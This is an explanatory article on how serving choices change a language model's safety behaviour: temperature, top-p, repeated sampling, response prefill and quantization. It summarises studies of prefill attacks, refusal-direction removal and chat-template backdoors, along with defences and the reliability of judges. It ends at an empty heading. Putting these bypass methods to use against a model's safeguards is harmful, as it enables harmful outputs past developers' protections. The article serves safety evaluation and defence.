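# Red teaming the inference stack: how sampling, decoding, quantization, caching and speculative decoding affect a language model's safety

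## How a language model is served, and where a reply can be changed

A large language model predicts text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far. A chatbot's reply is a long series of such predictions. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which other software must run. That software turns a user's message into input, picks each piece of the reply from the model's predictions, ends the reply, and does this for many users at once. The inference stack, or serving pipeline, is all the software and settings between the request and the reply. Its central component is a serving engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp.

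Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Testers of language models have mostly varied the prompt, rewording a harmful request to see whether the model still declines it. They can also keep the prompt the same and change the stack that runs the model. This matters because a model's safety tests and its daily use often happen on different stacks, run by different people. A developer trains the model, a host runs it, and a caller sends it requests, though one company can do all three. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and host it with whatever software and settings they like. A closed model runs only on services that its developer runs or licenses, so it runs on a narrower range of stacks, but still more than one.

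### The path of a request

A conversation reaches the stack as a list of messages, each with the role of system (for standing instructions), user or assistant. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, turns the list into one string. It adds markers that show who is speaking, and usually a final marker that opens the model's turn. According to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software library, a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Two models trained from the same base can require different markers, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform much worse. Because the reply is a continuation of the string, whoever assembles the string can also write the reply's first words and let the model continue from there, which is called response prefill. The guide presents it for ordinary purposes, such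 as getting an answer in a fixed data format.

Next the engine processes the prompt. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows this step through the code of vLLM as it stood in August 2025. The engine converts the string into token numbers and passes them all through the model, in one go or in a few large chunks. (Engineers call this the prefill phase, which has nothing to do with response prefill.) At each of the model's layers, every token gets its own list of numbers, its activations. From the activations at the last position the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

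$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The engine chooses the next token from the model's list of probabilities. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. Settings such as temperature change the probabilities before the draw. A caller can also ask for constrained decoding, in which the engine excludes every token that would break a given format or grammar and chooses among the rest.

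The engine then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token, the reply reaches its length limit, or the reply contains a stop string set by the caller. Each token becomes input for all later ones, so a different early choice can lead to an entirely different reply.

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but the computed probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, the rounding depends on the order of the sums, and that order can vary with the hardware and the number of requests sharing it. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these small differences can change which one is chosen. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, devotes one chapter to how greedy decoding does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results, and another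 to text that changes when the engine reuses cached work. The problem may not appear on a fixed setup. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from unchanged weights with each of two small models and got the same text every time.

Producing a reply this way is slow because, for each new token, the engine has to read the model's weights and what it has stored about the earlier text from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Many of the optimizations that hosts use are meant to reduce this reading time.

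Quantized weights are the simplest of them. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Kaya notes that this shrinks the file to about a quarter of its original size and leaves the model nearly as capable. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually copies of this kind. The KV cache stores keys and values, the intermediate results the model uses to attend to earlier tokens, so that each step has to process only the newest token. The cache takes up memory, and hosts compress it or share parts of it between requests that begin with the same text. A draft model is a small, fast model that guesses several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses in a single pass and keeps or rejects them under an acceptance rule, so one pass of the large model can yield several tokens. The version of vLLM that Gordic described had no separate draft model and used guessing methods that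 need less compute. Version 0.19, the engine in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), does run a draft model.

### What safety training does to the probabilities

A model trained only on bulk text will continue almost any prompt. Developers then train it further, on examples of good replies and on rewards for preferred ones, so that it declines harmful requests. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, define the aim as a refusal probability of approximately 1 for a malicious prompt.

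Softmax gives every token some probability above zero, so training can make a harmful opening rare but not impossible. Suppose training has raised the probability of a first token that begins a refusal to 0.98. Greedy decoding then opens with a refusal every time. With the same weights and prompt, an engine that samples from the probabilities opens some other way about 2% of the time.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly a reply's opening words affect the rest of it. The paper used a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions and the Llama-2 and Gemma models, both long since superseded. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its replies with the most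 effective of five refusing openings reduced that figure to 2.1%, and for Gemma's base model the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has never learned to refuse will usually finish a refusal that has been started for it, because that's how such sentences continue in ordinary text.

This suggests a shortcut. Training could make a model look safe by changing the first few tokens and hardly anything after them. To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to a base model and its safety-trained version, and at each position compared the two models' next-token probabilities. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part:

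$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the trained model predicted nearly what the untrained one did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to how models are ordinarily trained. People don't write example replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse. And when training rewards a model for its own replies, those replies nearly always open with a refusal, so training rarely corrects the later tokens of a harmful answer.

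If that's right, a change to the stack can make a reply harmful by altering only the opening.

The pattern is less clear in newer models, especially those that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 open the great majority of their replies to harmful requests with an agreeable word, even when they go on to refuse. The opening words therefore no longer show whether the model will refuse, but the first word still affects the rest of the reply. When the researchers forced a single safety-related word into that position, the share of harmful replies on one benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the other.

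In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the word itself did little better than guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the reply began, so much of the decision is made before the sampler chooses any token. An early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since some requests are plainly harmful, but long reasoning seems to give less protection than its length suggests.

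Shallowness also appears to result from how developers have trained models, and to be something they can change. A method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, averaged over positions 20 to 100 of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request before committing to a response, in which the effect of training spreads over the whole assessment. Even in models without such training, some internal signs of harm persist deep into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn into a partly written harmful answer. It reports that activations at the marker clearly indicate that the content is harmful, while activations at the answer's own tokens indicate this much less clearly.

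### A direction for refusal

The activations at any one position are a list of thousands of numbers, and one can treat the list as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over harmful instructions, averaged them again over harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

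They did this in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the component along this direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, it refused harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Because both interventions changed the model's behaviour, they are stronger evidence that the direction affects refusal than a correlation would be.

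The word "single" has held up less well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse", so a model can encode a request as harmful and still comply. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions clearly differed, but adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased the refusal. Removing the safety direction, however, left a good part of the non-safety refusals in place. For harmful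 requests, then, the 2024 result still describes what happens when someone adds or removes the direction, but it explains much less about how refusal works.

The evidence is mixed on whether activations along the refusal direction can show that a model's refusal has weakened. Yang and colleagues tracked these activations and saw the signal drop at the first token of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which also studied distilled DeepSeek models but measured refusal with a trained classifier, found the drop in the last few tokens before the answer, and little or no drop in better-aligned models. Kaya tested the measure on quantized models. The 4-bit copy of one model had moved along the refusal direction as predicted and had become more compliant, but other altered copies had moved nearly as far with no change in behaviour. A host will therefore have to look at replies to know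 whether a change to the stack has weakened refusal.

### Counting harmful replies

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests with an attack, and use "harmfulness rate" for tests without one. Both rates use the same calculation, and it is hard to say which name applies when a host only rounds some weights.

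There are usually too many replies for people to label by hand. The crudest automated method searches for stock refusal phrases, so it misses refusals in unusual words and counts gibberish as compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one from phrase matching and one from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Most studies now use a judge model, either a specialised classifier like Llama Guard 2 or a general chatbot with instructions. Phrase matching and judge models can give different results on the same text, as they do in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026), a test of compressed KV caches.

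The most worrying audit of the judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 replies to harmful requests, most of them obtained by known attacks. People rated only 1,437 of the replies harmful, and on a balanced subset several widely used judges did little better than chance. Combining judges by vote didn't fix this, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. This matters for studies such as Ri and colleagues', whose labels come from a vote of four classifiers. However, the audit included only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so it could reveal false alarms but not misses, and its accuracy figures describe hard cases.

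Other audits found different results. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies, and that all five errors overstated the harm. Kaya's judge understated it. For one model, it labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while the human labels implied 38.3%. Much of the gap came from a length limit that cut replies off just as they began to comply. The judge mostly counted a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared in it, while the human annotator (Kaya alone) also counted replies that had plainly started to deliver it.

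Some of this is disagreement about what counts as harm, which a better judge wouldn't remove. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies, weighted towards cases where judges disagreed. After they settled their differences, 108 replies were still ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear replies, and Llama Guard on 102.

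An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the judge is named and has been checked against human labels. Comparing the rates of two stacks is more reliable, provided the same judge reads both sets of replies and errs equally on each. But a change to the stack that makes replies longer, more garbled or more likely to hit the length limit may change how often the judge is wrong as well as how often the model's replies are harmful.

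### Who makes the change

The same model can start giving different replies for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Sometimes a caller has used a setting that the service offers, such as temperature, response prefill or a required output format. Zhang and colleagues point out that constrained decoding, which enforces an output format, leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, so a filter that reads prompts has nothing new to detect. The caller needs no special access to use these settings, and the operator can limit or withdraw them.

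More often, a host has probably changed something to save money, such as by rounding the weights, trimming the cache, adding a draft model, or processing users' requests in larger batches. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines whether batching, which engineers tend to regard as a matter of speed, also changes refusals, and argues that a model's safety evaluation should include how it is deployed. Because nobody means any harm, nobody may be checking for it. Running the same tests before and after the change helps.

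Finally, an attacker can corrupt a component that a host then trusts. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the chat template and leaves the weights intact. Repeating the developer's safety tests may not expose a component built to pass them, so the host also has to verify where each component came from.

The technique alone doesn't show which of these situations applies. Rounding weights is a routine way to save resources, but an attacker can also prepare a model that misbehaves only after someone rounds its weights. In all of these situations, the developer's test results came from a particular stack, with its own template, numerical precision, decoding rule and length limit. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, always used greedy decoding and stopped every reply at 512 tokens. Verma concludes that inference results are conditional measurements.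 For a safety claim, meaning a statement that a system will not do a specified harmful thing, the practical question is whether a result measured on one stack holds on another.

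## Sampling settings: refusals that change with temperature and random seed

An engine that samples doesn't have to use the model's probabilities as they stand. Temperature, a positive number $T$ that the caller or host sets, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens more strongly, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Temperature raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. In the earlier example of a refusing first token with probability 0.98, suppose a single complying token has the other 0.02, so the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of refusing. Temperature 2 takes the square root of the odds, making them 7 to 1 and raising the complying token's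 probability to 0.125. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, and the probability falls to about 0.0004.

A model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of which would make no sense at any given point, and a high temperature makes these tokens more likely. Engines can therefore exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The engine then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and samples the next token from them.

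The top-p or top-k cutoff can determine whether a refusal is certain. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, the refusing token in the example reaches the threshold by itself, so the engine never draws the complying one. If the engine applies temperature before the cutoff, temperature 2 lowers the refusing token's probability to 0.875, which is below the threshold, and the engine can draw the complying token. A reported temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the top-p and top-k values.

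The randomness comes from a random number generator that starts from a value called the seed. Researchers change the seed to get a new sample while keeping everything else fixed.

### Many draws from one prompt

If a prompt has probability $p$ of getting a compliant reply on each draw, all $n$ draws refuse with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one compliant reply}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the model complies with probability $p = 0.02$ on each draw, a single test will nearly always produce a refusal, but the chance of at least one compliant reply in 50 draws is about 64%. Exploiting this takes no skill, only repeated requests. The chance is the same when fifty users each ask once, even if none of them is attempting an attack.

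The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that $p$ stays the same. Fresh seeds on an unchanged stack come close to meeting these assumptions. The more common mistake is to use a benchmark's average rate as $p$. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, drew ten replies to each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's draws were not refusals. If every prompt had the same risk, about 43% of them would have got at least one non-refusal in ten draws. The measured share was only 17.2%, because the non-refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

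The assumption that repeated draws are independent is least plausible at temperature zero, where they often produce the same reply. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) took 100 draws per prompt, treated each as an independent trial, and found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater reads the 5.5% as a sign that unsafe replies occur at random even at temperature zero, but it could equally come from a few prompts that fail every time.

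Replies still vary somewhat at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted models, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical replies 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

### How often the verdict flips

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording added, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with top-p and top-k switched off. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of the requests got more than one label. Those figures mix the effects of seed and temperature. When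 only the seed varied, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

The judge caused some of these flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy replies to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently because Larsen had run it at its default temperature, where its labels can vary between runs. A second judge labelled the replies of two of the models, and when Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Labelling errors made up a larger share of the changes in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, which varied batching rather than temperature. A hand check there found that only 17 of 63 changed labels reflected a real change in behaviour.

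Larsen's average flip rate also depends on how partial compliance is counted. The rate is 24.9% when partial compliance is its own label, 17.8% when it counts as compliance, and 11.4% when it counts as refusal. So about one request in nine moved into or out of full compliance. Many of the unstable requests were also ones where the harm is debatable. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of 112 requests about copyrighted text had no label that applied to at least 16 of 20 replies. All 15 self-harm requests got the same label on at least 16.

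Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested a larger grid of nine models, three numerical precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. Among the more vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, while average attack success changed only modestly. The 53.0% figure isn't directly comparable with Larsen's because the models and judges differ, and because a flip rate can only rise as a tester draws more samples.

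### A changed label and a changed rate

Half the verdicts can flip while the average hardly moves. If 100 prompts each have a one in ten chance of getting a harmful reply, the harmful rate is roughly 10% in every run of the benchmark, yet after 20 runs about 88 of the prompts have flipped at least once. If instead ten of the prompts always get a harmful reply and the other ninety never do, the rate is still 10% in every run, but none of the verdicts flip.

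A flipped label on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a setting made a model less safe. Kaya saw labels flip in the same way in 8-bit copies of models, though the overall rate did not change. A study has to show a change in that rate to establish that temperature weakens refusal, and for temperatures up to 1.0 the evidence is mixed. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, compared temperature 0.7 with greedy decoding in six models and found no significant difference. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) made the same comparison over five seeds and found that the higher temperature made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested.

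Monteuuis and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded against a model. Raising that model's temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Some of that change may be noise, because the paper refers in one place to a test set of ten prompts, where a single prompt changes the rate by ten points. Elsewhere it gives the number of prompts as 1,000.

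The judge's temperature mattered much more. Monteuuis and colleagues asked the judge for ten verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if all ten were "harmful". For one attack, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 cut the success rate from 86% to 32%. At temperature 0, the ten verdicts always agreed. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes no extra effort and removes a large source of false flips, but the repeatable labels can still be wrong.

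### Harmful replies and incoherent ones

Larsen suggests that compliance may have been low at temperature 1.0 because some replies were too incoherent to help anyone. A judge that looks for harmful content will probably count such a reply as safe, whereas phrase matching counts it as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which one model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8. Every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, so the attack success rate by that measure was 100%. Other scoring methods gave sharply different rates for the same answers.

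Howard and colleagues dealt with this by counting incoherent text separately. They tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, with ten seeds at each temperature. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged gibberish and repetition. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p, the detector flagged 70.5% of replies at temperature 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0, so the researchers gave that model a sampler whose cutoff adapts to how spread out the token probabilities are. The other six models kept their default or recommended top-p and top-k.

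Of the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, the table gives the share that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten sampled responses. The measurements are from Howard and colleagues.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
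| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

This is the clearest evidence that temperature itself weakens refusal, because the rate rises in every model and gibberish can't account for it. Some of the lost refusals are improvements, though, because about half the prompts were ones a model should answer, and the table includes cases where a model had wrongly refused one of those. The classifiers' errors probably make the rate too low, since all five of their mistakes in a check of 50 replies against human labels took a non-refusal for a refusal. Prompts that a model already answered harmlessly rarely drew harmful replies, at most 1.4% of the time at temperature 2.0.

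### Testing with more than one draw

Larsen recommends sampling several responses per prompt, at least three for a benchmark and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy. This advice is based on how often a small sample gives the same answer as the majority of all the responses sampled. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority on 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. A sample of three raised the match rate at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%.

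Agreement with the majority is a strange target for a safety test, though. A prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in five counts as refused, and the fifth reply is the one a safety claim has to worry about. If the aim is to rule out rare failures, three draws achieve very little. When $n$ draws produce no failure, the largest failure probability still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

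$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

Three clean draws leave room for a failure rate of 63%, 20 for about 14%, and 100 for about 3%.

Repeated sampling is expensive mostly because every reply must be generated and labelled. With 20 draws per prompt, Larsen's 876 prompts and four models produced 70,080 replies, all of which the judge had to read. Broadwater planned 100 draws per prompt at temperature zero but only 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, partly to limit labelling costs and partly because failures should surface sooner when replies vary more. Larsen recommends the opposite, one draw at temperature zero and more as the temperature rises. Larsen's approach uses the budget better, since draws at temperature zero mostly repeat the same reply, but claims about rare failures require far more than three or ten draws in total.

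Extrapolation requires fewer draws. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a method by Feng and colleagues (2026) that fits a curve to how the failure probability varies across prompts, then uses about 100 draws to predict the success rate over 1,000 draws. The prediction depends on the curve's shape near zero, where the least data is available to check it.

Several of these papers also recommend that evaluators report more than an average. Prasad and Pal ask for a measure of stability across samples whenever a safety claim covers higher temperatures, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calls for the cumulative chance of failure over repeated requests. Howard and colleagues' any-of-ten figure is a worst-case rate of this kind. Such rates are very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags a random 1% of safe replies, then after 100 draws per prompt it will have flagged at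 least one reply for about 63% of the prompts that drew only safe replies. Evaluators have to check the flagged replies before the worst-case rate means much, but that is far less work than checking every reply.

Opinions differ somewhat on which settings to report. Monteuuis and colleagues insist on reporting the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts, but think the tested model's temperature can be left out, because changing it didn't alter which attacks ranked highest. That's reasonable for ranking attacks, but a developer who states how often a model refuses also has to report its temperature, top-p and top-k, since the rates in the table depend on them.

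A host can also try to make the deployed model behave more like the tested one. The simplest way is to decode greedily, which makes the text less varied, or to stop callers from changing the settings, as Anthropic has done in its API. Howard and colleagues propose a more targeted method, in which the engine first decodes greedily and compares the growing text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text keeps matching, the caller gets the greedy refusal. As soon as it stops matching, the engine discards it and samples a reply at the requested temperature. A few tokens are usually enough to decide, because refusals are formulaic. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began with the same four words.

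At temperature 2.0, this method raised the average share of greedy refusals that survived sampling from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten draws fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. For requests the model didn't refuse, the median waiting time grew by 2.2% to 4.3%. The method can only preserve refusals that greedy decoding would have produced, so it doesn't stop harmful requests that the model answers at temperature zero.

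## Fixing how a reply begins or what form it takes

A high temperature makes a refusal less likely, but the engine can still sample one. Response prefill lets the caller write the start of the reply, and constrained decoding makes the engine enforce a format. Both are meant to make replies more reliable, but they can do more damage than a high temperature because they can keep the model from using the words it normally refuses with.

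### Response prefill

When a caller supplies the start of a reply, the text the model continues doesn't show which words the caller wrote and which the model generated. If the supplied words imply that the model has agreed to help, it becomes unlikely to refuse, particularly if its safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a reply.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, ran the largest test of prefill attacks so far, on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They tried each harmful request with 115 openings, made up of five versions of each of 23 kinds of opening, none tailored to a particular model. The main test set had 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

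Two judge models read each request and reply, but not the supplied opening. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help someone do harm, and the other labelled it harmful or safe. A reply counted as a success only if the first judge rated it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found a few false positives and false negatives. They didn't check whether the technical content was correct.

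The control was 115 attempts at each request with no prefill. It was needed because repeated attempts alone could have explained much of the result. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave at least one harmful reply in those 115 attempts for 83% of the requests.

Prefilling still made a large difference in tests of six large recent models. Under the strategy that worked best on each model, GLM-4.7 gave harmful replies to 74% of requests, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next did so for over 90%. The share of requests that drew a harmful reply under at least one of the 23 strategies approached 100% for nearly every model. The main exception was the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next had refused most reliably without prefill, so ordinary refusal tests poorly predicted how a model would respond once someone else had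 started its reply.

Larger models were not clearly safer. Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the Qwen3 models' reasoning, and the table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply.

| Qwen3 model | No prefill, any of 115 attempts | Most effective strategy | Any of 23 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74.9% | 81.6% | 91.6% |
| 1.7B | 60.3% | 80.4% | 93.3% |
| 4B | 31.8% | 74.3% | 92.2% |
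| 8B | 41.9% | 68.7% | 95.0% |
| 14B | 40.2% | 55.3% | 96.1% |
| 30B-A3B | 23.5% | 53.1% | 89.9% |
| 32B | 65.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |

The last column barely changes with size, and the other families with several sizes mostly showed the same pattern, though larger Qwen3-2507 Thinking models were more vulnerable. The middle column falls as the models grow, then rises at 32B, but the strict judging rule may account for some of the fall. For the 14B model, each judge alone scored the most effective strategy above 90%, while requiring both to agree gave 55.3%, so they must often have flagged different replies. Requiring agreement protects against false alarms, which matters when one flagged reply in 115 decides the result, but it probably also discards some harmful replies.

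In a reasoning model, a prefill can start either the reasoning or the final answer. When the prefill started the reasoning, the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models typically put the harmful content there and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these replies as successful attacks because the content was usually well organised and detailed. That's the right count for someone running the model, who sees everything it writes, but a service that hid the reasoning would show its user only the refusal.

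When the prefill started GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, only 25% of requests succeeded, even with all 23 strategies available, compared with at least 99% when the prefill skipped the reasoning and started the final answer. Reasoning therefore protected this model more than one would expect from Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is mostly settled when the reasoning begins, though they studied other models and didn't force an opening on them. Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS-120B worse at other work, lowering its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. Newer Qwen models mostly reasoned even when the prefill was meant to skip that step.

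This resistance was weaker against prefills tailored to the particular model. A tailored prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests with GPT-OSS-120B and lowered the model's mathematics score by only 4.8 points. With Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 points above the best general strategy. The tailored prefills took little effort to write, so a low success rate for general prefills doesn't establish that a model is robust.

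A developer who tested only the obvious opening, a short expression of general agreement, could underestimate how well prefilling works. Across the six large models, that opening succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, while the most effective strategy averaged 73.7%.

The requests in this study mostly asked for general information and needed little reasoning, so the rates may differ for harder technical tasks. Several of the largest models also ran at reduced numerical precision, which is another change to the stack, though the control runs presumably used the same precision. Someone who holds a model's weights could edit them to remove its refusals, so prefilling mainly gives that person a more convenient method.

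### Defences against a forced opening

A company that hosts a closed model can filter requests and replies outside the model, or refuse prefills. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn these protections off. Struppek and colleagues therefore urge developers to build resistance into the model itself, but they did not test any way of doing so.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method designed to defend against attacks through the prompt. When its developers tested it on five models against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, it cut the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. But for Llama3-8B, the rate after training was still between 83.5% and 87.5%. The developers concluded that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefilling.

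*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 44.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 69.3% to 73.4% for other methods of preserving safety. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the rate for the uncompromised base model was already 47.4%. The method restored that model's existing protection and lowered the rate by about three more points.

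A model trained on forced openings may have only memorised them instead of learning to recover. *INSEP* (2026), a training method designed mainly to stop people from editing refusal out of a model's weights, addresses this by pairing each harmful prompt with an opening drawn at random from a pool of 86, in varied styles and layouts. Its evaluation uses openings outside that pool. Long openings are also harder to recover from. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models trained to recover from harmful openings by giving them much longer ones. At 500 tokens, the models refused within the next 50 tokens only about 40% of the time.

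A defence can also act while the model is running. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary, to track two internal signals through a forced opening. One signal was associated with words about harm and the other with words of refusal. Both weakened as the opening went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model wrote the rest. This fits the earlier evidence that models encode "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse".

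Their defence, also called J-Anchor, reads both signals just before the forced opening starts, when the model has processed only the request. If neither signal is high enough, the defence leaves the request alone. Otherwise it uses the stronger one to set a target for the refusal signal, and adjusts the activations to raise that signal whenever it falls below the target. It keeps doing this while the model writes its own part of the reply. In tests on four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, J-Anchor substantially reduced attack success for both short and long openings, and largely preserved harmless replies and mathematical ability. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how J-Anchor would handle a prefill inside the reasoning. The defence doesn't change the weights, so a host can easily add it, but anyone running the model at home can easily leave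 it out.

### Constrained decoding

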